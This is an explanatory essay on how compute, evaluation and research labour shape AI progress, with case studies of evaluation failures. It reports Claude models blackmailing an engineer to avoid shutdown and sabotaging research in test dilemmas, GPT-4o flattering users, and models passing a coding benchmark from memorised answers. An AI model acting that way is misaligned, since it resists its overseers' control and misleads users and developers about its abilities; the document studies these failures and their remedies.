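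This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but the forecasts extended less than threefold, whereas OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 extended 10,000-fold. A test half as long as the full run helps a developer decide whether to continue, but running one for each of many ideas takes a lot of compute. The larger model also matched the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, which gives an advantage to a developer with enough compute to start from a bigger model. On this evidence, a large compute budget matters more for choosing reinforcement-learning methods than for choosing the main training methods.

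### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use loss to compare their models and to set shared safety limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes most AI techniques as ways to use the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the data. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rank models in the same order.

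Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, while admitting that they would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders then called for labs to agree on limits to AI's abilities and to put safeguards in place before each increase in those abilities.

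Small experiments predict loss best, but loss doesn't capture everything that matters about a model, so predicting it well is not enough to predict capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after its main training. But he objects to relying on it for safety limits. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises his three reasons: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test, and a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

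Kaplan supports the first objection with scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either model but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. A developer judging its research only by loss would have missed most of this progress.

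The table also gives some support to Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 use, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss may therefore be a good guide when developers use similar methods after the main training, though two models are little evidence.

Losses are harder to compare between companies. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, as well as on the data. If one tokenizer divides a passage into 100 tokens and another into 80, two models that predict the passage equally well will have losses per token that differ by 25%. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worried that its figures did not correct for this. According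 to oaoage, Kaplan accepts that the two companies' losses are not directly comparable and compares only how fast they fall.

The loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in the first period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Small pretraining experiments could then have predicted full-scale results perfectly and still been little help in predicting which of OpenAI's models customers would prefer.

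### Why capable models are harder to test

Even full-scale tests are becoming less informative. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check. The post's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

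METR had difficulty measuring an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had guessed how long a person would need for many of them. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, but Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest.

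Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they take a lot of work to make and test. If a model solves seven out of ten tasks of a given length, its true success rate could be from about 35% to 93%, and narrowing that range takes many more tasks. Timing three people on each of a hundred 27-hour tasks, for example, would take 8,100 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person.

Outside checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks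 and 26 models, and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were little harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Random error could change which developer appears to lead, though an error that affects every model equally would not. The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that a rival whose true time horizon was twice as long might look no better.

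Work that needs judgement is even harder to measure, because no program can check the answer. METR added some tasks of this kind in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff found none of the designs useful. This suggests that developers still needed people to work out what to test, even though their models could by then do a great deal of programming.

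## Whether better evaluation or more research labour can replace compute

A developer with fewer chips than its rivals can try to keep up by choosing its experiments better or by putting more researchers on them. How well either works depends on what research compute is used for and how much a researcher can achieve without more compute.

### Where research compute goes

Denain and Wu's estimates of the share of research compute spending that went to final runs (10% at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax) start from totals in company documents: figures OpenAI showed to investors, and the Chinese companies' stock-market filings. None of the three published the cost of its final runs, so for most models Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP and converted it to dollars:

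cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2.2 million on chips rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, assuming 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Utilisation could plausibly be from 15% to 35% and the price from $1.50 to $3, so the cost could range from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

OpenAI's share is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, the main expense, by multiplying the likely number of chips by the likely length of the training run. The estimate ranges from $130 million to $1.2 billion, but even the high figure is only about a quarter of the $5 billion total. That total includes a guess that OpenAI spread some of its research costs over two years in its accounts. Over three years, the total would be $6 billion. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model and falls to about 12% if that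 model's family is excluded.

Direct measurements of a smaller project agree. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted 8.34 million chip-hours for training and developing Olmo 3, and 82% of them went to development, meaning experiments, tuning and failed runs. The share varied by stage:

| Stage | Share spent on development |
|---|---|
| Main training on text | 68.5% |
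| Reinforcement learning | 91–93% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 97.1% |
| Later training on selected data, and data mixing | 97.5% |

For earlier Olmo models, development took only about half. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to the number of stages, because each has its own settings and data to work out. For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) puts the final training at less than 4% of the project's compute. Failed experiments took 10%, so avoiding them would have saved only a small part of the compute used outside the final training.

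When a large share of compute goes to experiments, both chips and good selection are valuable. Suppose a rival had half of OpenAI's 2024 budget, or $2.5 billion, and spent the same $500 million on final runs. It would have $2 billion for experiments compared with OpenAI's $4.5 billion, so it would need to gain 2.25 times as much from each dollar to match OpenAI. When improvements can be combined, the total gain is proportional to the number of experiments multiplied by r, the correlation between test results and true effects. If OpenAI's r were 0.4, the rival would need an r of 0.9. If OpenAI's r were above 0.44, the rival could not catch up through better selection alone, because r cannot exceed 1. Better selection can therefore replace this much compute only if the leader selects badly, unless the better selection method also makes each experiment cheaper.

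### Ideas that needed little compute

Many useful ideas came from much smaller experiments than these budgets suggest. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP of the experiments reported in the original paper and noted how much hardware the researchers had.

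About half of the 36 innovations needed no more FLOP than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could do in about 45 hours at 25% utilisation. Nine innovations used a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training data and parameters among chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

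These figures cover only the experiments that researchers published. If one idea in twenty works, and failures use as much compute as successes, finding each innovation takes twenty times as much compute as the successful experiment alone. Barnett also leaves out later work to confirm that an idea holds at larger scale, the secret methods of closed developers, and everything after the main training. The catalogue counts every innovation equally, so half the list could account for much less than half the progress.

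The compute used to develop innovations is also rising. Among those that used a significant amount, the FLOP grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, or about $2 million of compute at the prices above. Part of the growth may reflect researchers using the chips they have. That expense would exclude many universities but is small for a frontier developer. This evidence suggests that all frontier companies can afford to develop a typical idea, and that a compute advantage lets a company try more ideas and confirm them more thoroughly.

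### How far researchers can replace chips

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research. With equal weights on compute, K, and labour, L, their formula for research output is:

output = [½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

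Suppose K and L both start at 1, and a developer then gets 100 times the labour with no extra compute. If σ is 0.5, output rises to:

1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 100) ≈ 2

If σ is 2, it rises to:

(½ + ½ × √100)² ≈ 30

| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output if compute then doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 30 | 33 |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double output, and an extra chip is extremely valuable to the developer. If the elasticity is 2, the developer has little use for more chips because labour does most of the work they would have done.

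Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how developers responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. If the relative price of compute halves and developers then use twice as much compute per employee, σ is 1. If they use six times as much, σ is about 2.6. The data cover only 27 company-years, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute (σ) was 2.58 when compute was measured in FLOP, so labour could easily replace it. The estimate fell to −0.10 when compute was measured by the number of experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its best models. A company whose models and research compute both grow tenfold can run no more of these experiments than before. A negative σ is impossible in the model used, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of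 zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The ratio probably did change, since Ai2 went from using roughly as much compute for development as for its final runs to using more than four times as much. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation behind the second estimate, which helps explain why the equation fits almost perfectly. The first estimate depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated, and another method lowered it to 0.89.

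*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls these findings inconclusive. It suggests that developers randomly vary how much staff and compute research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

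In Whitfill and Wu's model, better evaluation raises a factor called x. If a developer can extrapolate accurately from experiments that use a thousandth of the frontier's compute, x is 1,000, and the developer can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. If frontier-scale experiments are the scarce input, raising x tenfold has the same effect as multiplying research compute by ten. This is the best argument that evaluation can replace compute, but it applies only to results that small experiments predict reliably.

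### What evaluation costs

Evaluation takes compute as well. A multiple-choice test takes little because the model writes only a few tokens per question, but it may write hundreds of thousands in one attempt at a long agent task, such as fixing a large program. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference developers use in their research, so the total compute used for testing at frontier companies is unknown.

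The closest measurements come from reinforcement learning, where the model also has to generate an answer before anyone can grade it. Generating answers took 87% of the energy used to post-train Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, not counting the stages it shared with other versions. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and the training chips were idle about three quarters of the time. Morrison and colleagues expect agent tasks to need many more tokens, possibly orders of magnitude more.

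The cost also rises steeply when the developer wants to detect small improvements. Suppose two recipes each succeed on about half of a set of agent tasks, and their true success rates differ by d. By the earlier formula for comparing noisy scores, a 95% chance of picking the better recipe requires this many independent attempts with each:

n ≈ 1.35 ÷ d²

Erdil and colleagues' assumptions of 500,000 tokens per attempt and $15 per million tokens put the cost at $7.50 an attempt.

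| True difference | Attempts with each recipe | Cost of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 541 | $8,100 |
| 2 points | 3,380 | $51,000 |
| 1 point | 13,500 | $203,000 |

A developer would pay less than this, because $15 is the customer price and giving both recipes the same tasks removes some of the noise. Still, a hundred comparisons at the one-point level would cost $20 million. That is 0.4% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, but 14% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year. A poorer developer that hopes to make up for its lack of chips with precise agent tests may not be able to afford enough tests.

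Developers can't save compute by running these tests on small models, because small models fail nearly all long tasks whichever training recipe is used. To measure the ability to complete long tasks, a developer has to train and run a model large enough to have it.

### When AI supplies the labour

AI could increase research labour far more than hiring could. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude's share of the progress may differ from the share of the work it led.

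Research labour done by AI also uses chips. AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. OpenAI wrote that month, in a passage Cunningham and colleagues quote, that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, but growth at that rate soon leaves fewer chips for other research.

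The most detailed outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. Its size is uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models gives 1.4, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80% figure.

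Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and some of the speed-up then comes from the extra compute. Tadepalli uses this formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit, and AI's share of the acceleration would fall from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, but it is plausible given You's finding that the company's total compute spending grows about fourfold a year. The division of credit depends partly on definitions, because AI would be the reason Anthropic wanted the extra chips. But if Tadepalli is right, AI labour has done more to increase Anthropic's demand for research compute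 than to replace that compute.

Estimates differ widely on how much faster research labour must become to double the pace of progress. With fixed compute, Tadepalli's formula gives:

2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5

That figure covers software progress only. For AI progress overall, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight times. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed, which would be about 40-fold, given the roughly fourfold speed-up its employees reported. In all of these estimates, progress speeds up by less than labour does.

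Forecasts differed widely in November 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028. The main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. Ege Erdil was more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

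This disagreement depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, automated researchers could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips, provided that new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, they would soon lack the compute to run enough experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that an intelligence explosion on fixed chips would then require each discovery to make the next so much easier that human researchers could have caused an explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

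Cunningham and colleagues instead look at gains in model capability. Each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips if each point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, so it could easily be wrong by enough to change the conclusion.

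### Whether compute and evaluation become the scarce inputs

According to The Decoder's summary, in the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI develops its own successors and only compute limits the pace of progress. Tadepalli's formula implies a milder conclusion, that automating research would make a lead in compute matter more. When people do all the research, a company with the same staff as its rival and twice the chips progresses 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. If AI does all the research, the company progresses twice as fast, because the extra chips can run twice as many automated researchers as well as twice as many experiments.

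A developer with half the chips could still keep up if its model did about 3.5 times as much research per chip. The leader's advantage would also shrink because many researchers working in parallel duplicate some work, so doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this "stepping on toes."

Cheap labour also increases the need for accurate evaluation. Suppose people propose 1,000 ideas, of which one in twenty works, and a test accepts 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the useless ones. The developer adopts 40 good ideas and about 48 useless ones. If AI then proposes 5,000 ideas, of which one in a hundred works, the same test accepts 40 good ideas and about 248 useless ones. To get back to 48, the developer has to cut the share of useless ideas it accepts from 5% to about 1%, while still accepting 80% of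 the good ones. If the errors are random, that takes about 1.6 times as many measurements per idea, so testing all 5,000 takes eight times as much compute as testing the original 1,000. AI might propose better ideas than people do, which would make the extra labour much more useful.

People can also become the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code. If writing code takes 60% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 40% takes as long as before. AI can review code too, but the developer then needs a way to check whether the reviews are right.

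The shortage of trustworthy evaluation will probably be worse in some kinds of research than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, since a program can quickly confirm that the output is the same and measure the speed. They expect less help with architectures, which take more resources to check. A developer may have to train a large model to find out whether a new architecture works, so the shortage there is largely a shortage of compute.

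## What happened when internal evaluation failed

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had gaps in their tests and released something worse than they had before without noticing. Both companies later explained how it happened. Occasional failures like these are what we would expect if good tests matter as much as their supporters claim.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users that flattered them. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions, as OpenAI admitted a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward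 signal, which had been limiting flattery. Adding up the gains from separately tested changes assumes that the changes don't interact in this way.

Before the release, results from OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the few experts' concerns against the good test results and decided to release the new version.

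The A/B test was a weak check on this change because it used much the same measure as the training. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly on those ratings, so flattery that users enjoyed would raise its score both times. Testing on more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the model was flattering them. OpenAI needed a measure that the model could not improve by pleasing users, such as how often it agreed with someone who was plainly mistaken.

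OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend, from users' feedback and its own monitoring. On Sunday night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The fault lasted less than a week, and OpenAI did not estimate how many users or how much revenue it lost. Its first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its remedies needed little compute. In the fuller account, OpenAI announced that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release, even if the A/B results were good and the only contrary evidence was expert judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

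### Three faults in how Anthropic served Claude

A developer can also choose the right model but serve it to customers with faults that make its output worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults in the software and servers that ran Claude in August and September 2025.

The first problem began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made it far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected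 much more than others.

The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes excluded the most probable next token. Anthropic had seen a similar problem in December 2024 and written a workaround. In August it fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Whether the bug appeared depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on.

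Anthropic had benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and trial releases to small groups, and none of them revealed the problem. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still pass a test while giving users a worse experience. Anthropic also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose the model normally solves 70% of tasks and misrouting halves its chances. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the average score falls by 0.28 points, while chance alone gives a score on 500 questions a standard deviation of about 2 points. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 5.6 points. A careful test could detect that, but only if it ran on the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic tested regularly, but not continuously on the systems that served customers, and it promised to start doing so.

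Users noticed the faults before Anthropic did. Their complaints in early August looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September, a month after the fault appeared, and dealt with the other two faults between 2 and 12 September. It then built tests that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably, and adopted an exact method of picking the most probable tokens even though it made the software slightly slower.

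Anthropic ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, which gave it more capacity but meant that engineers had to check every change on each kind of chip. Two of the three faults arose on Google's chips. A developer that uses several kinds of chip to get enough compute therefore needs better tests than one that uses a single kind.

### Meta's special version of Llama 4

Meta's failure in April 2025 involved Chatbot Arena, a public ranking run by LMArena. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce scores like chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

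In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta announced that its new model Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it second. The same sentence attributed the score to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the model Meta released for download. Many users noticed that the two behaved very differently, as Lambert wrote at the time in Interconnects' *Llama 4*. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. According to The Decoder, the experimental version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of 101 models at its release on a broader index of capabilities.

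LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also tightened its rules. But Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the old rules did not expressly forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry experimental.

Yann LeCun went further in January 2026, while leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a start-up. He told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (Slashdot, *'Results Were Fudged'*). He said Mark Zuckerberg was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved. *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg then "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization".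 LeCun also criticized his new manager in the interview, so he was not a neutral witness, but his account of the benchmarks fits what outsiders had already found.

If LeCun is right, some of Meta's staff knew that the scores came from different models, so this was more a case of misleading reporting than of staff being fooled by their own test. Zuckerberg's reaction, as LeCun describes it, suggests that he had not known. An executive who believes inflated scores may make bad decisions about staff and chips.

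### Why the best of many scores is too high

Meta had also tested many versions privately. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They identified 27 private versions from Meta on the main ranking in March, or 43 including the separate ranking for models that read images. Google had ten. Private testing let developers try several versions and publish only the score of the one they released. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete on the same ranking.

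Publishing only the best score inflates it even if every version is equally good. Suppose a developer submits n identical copies of a model, and chance gives each score a standard deviation of σ. The best score will be too high by an average of:

inflation = σ × E[max of n]

E[max of n] is the same quantity as in the earlier formula for choosing the best of many candidates. If the models are evenly matched and there are no ties, σ is about 347 ÷ √votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

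| Copies submitted | E[max of n] | Inflation with 1,000 votes each | Inflation with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the 17-point gap could easily be due to chance, but a developer allowed to publish only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

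LMArena disputes how much this matters. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and argues that it disappears as new votes come in. If a model with 3,000 votes receives another 3,000 after release, its inflation halves. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that some versions are better than others and that a benchmark is meant to find the best one. Singh and colleagues used a simulation to argue for much larger gains, but the result depended on how much they assumed scores would vary. They also report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

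The top version's lead usually reflects both luck and real differences in quality. If the true quality of 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 11 points, the top-scoring version will appear to be 31 points above average after 1,000 votes, and about half of that lead will be luck. In its response, LMArena said it planned to mark a released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

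This does not explain most of what happened to Maverick. A 22-point advantage means winning 53% of votes against an equal opponent, which might be worth a handful of places but not thirty. New votes correct a score only if the developer releases the version it tested, and Meta released a different one. The problem is worse when a developer chooses a different version for each benchmark. Reporting the best of five equally good versions on every test raises each score by an average of 1.16 standard deviations, and users cannot get a single model that achieved all of those scores.

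A developer that uses the ranking to guide its own work also risks selecting for the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data mixtures that included between 0% and 70% data from the ranking. As that share increased, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little at other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show how far the model would have risen on the ranking itself. Still, a developer that looked only at ArenaHard would have overestimated how much its model had improved overall.

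### A benchmark that models had already seen

OpenAI's cleaned-up programming benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, failed more gradually. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. The review mentioned earlier covered the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that 82 of them had serious faults.

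If nobody could honestly pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score:

(500 − 82) ÷ 500 = 83.6%

The best models were within three points of that limit. A score above it would mean that a model had guessed what the faulty tests required or already knew the answers.

Some models had memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only, which the task did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software project, had added such a setting around version 4.1. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the industry's progress in six months, although GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing.

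OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task text. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. The experiment showed that contamination affected models from all three companies, but it did not measure how many points each company gained from it. A lead of two or three points on this benchmark therefore could not reliably show that one developer's model was better than another's.

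Contamination is also a problem for a developer's private decisions. OpenAI used the benchmark both to advertise its models and to track dangerous capabilities under its safety policy. A contaminated test can lead a developer to pay for a full-sized training run on the worse of two data mixes.

OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because about 30% of the tasks were broken. AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks to be faulty, and human engineers 34.1%. The agents found that 4.1% of the tasks had tests that were too lenient, which leaves about 23% with other faults, mostly ones that make an honest solution fail. A model that failed all of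 those tasks would score at most 77%, so the leading score of 80.3% suggests that models were again passing some tasks by guesswork or memory.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tests specifically for models, instead of adapting old problems from public projects. It had already described privately written tests with expert graders as resource-intensive, so the change may favour companies that can afford to keep replacing their tests.

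### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also knowingly spoil a test by training on similar cases. In 2025 Anthropic found that Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train this out of Claude Sonnet 4, measured by how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime.

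| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with the model behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the model also reasoning about its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| More of the previous material | about 85 million | about 1% |
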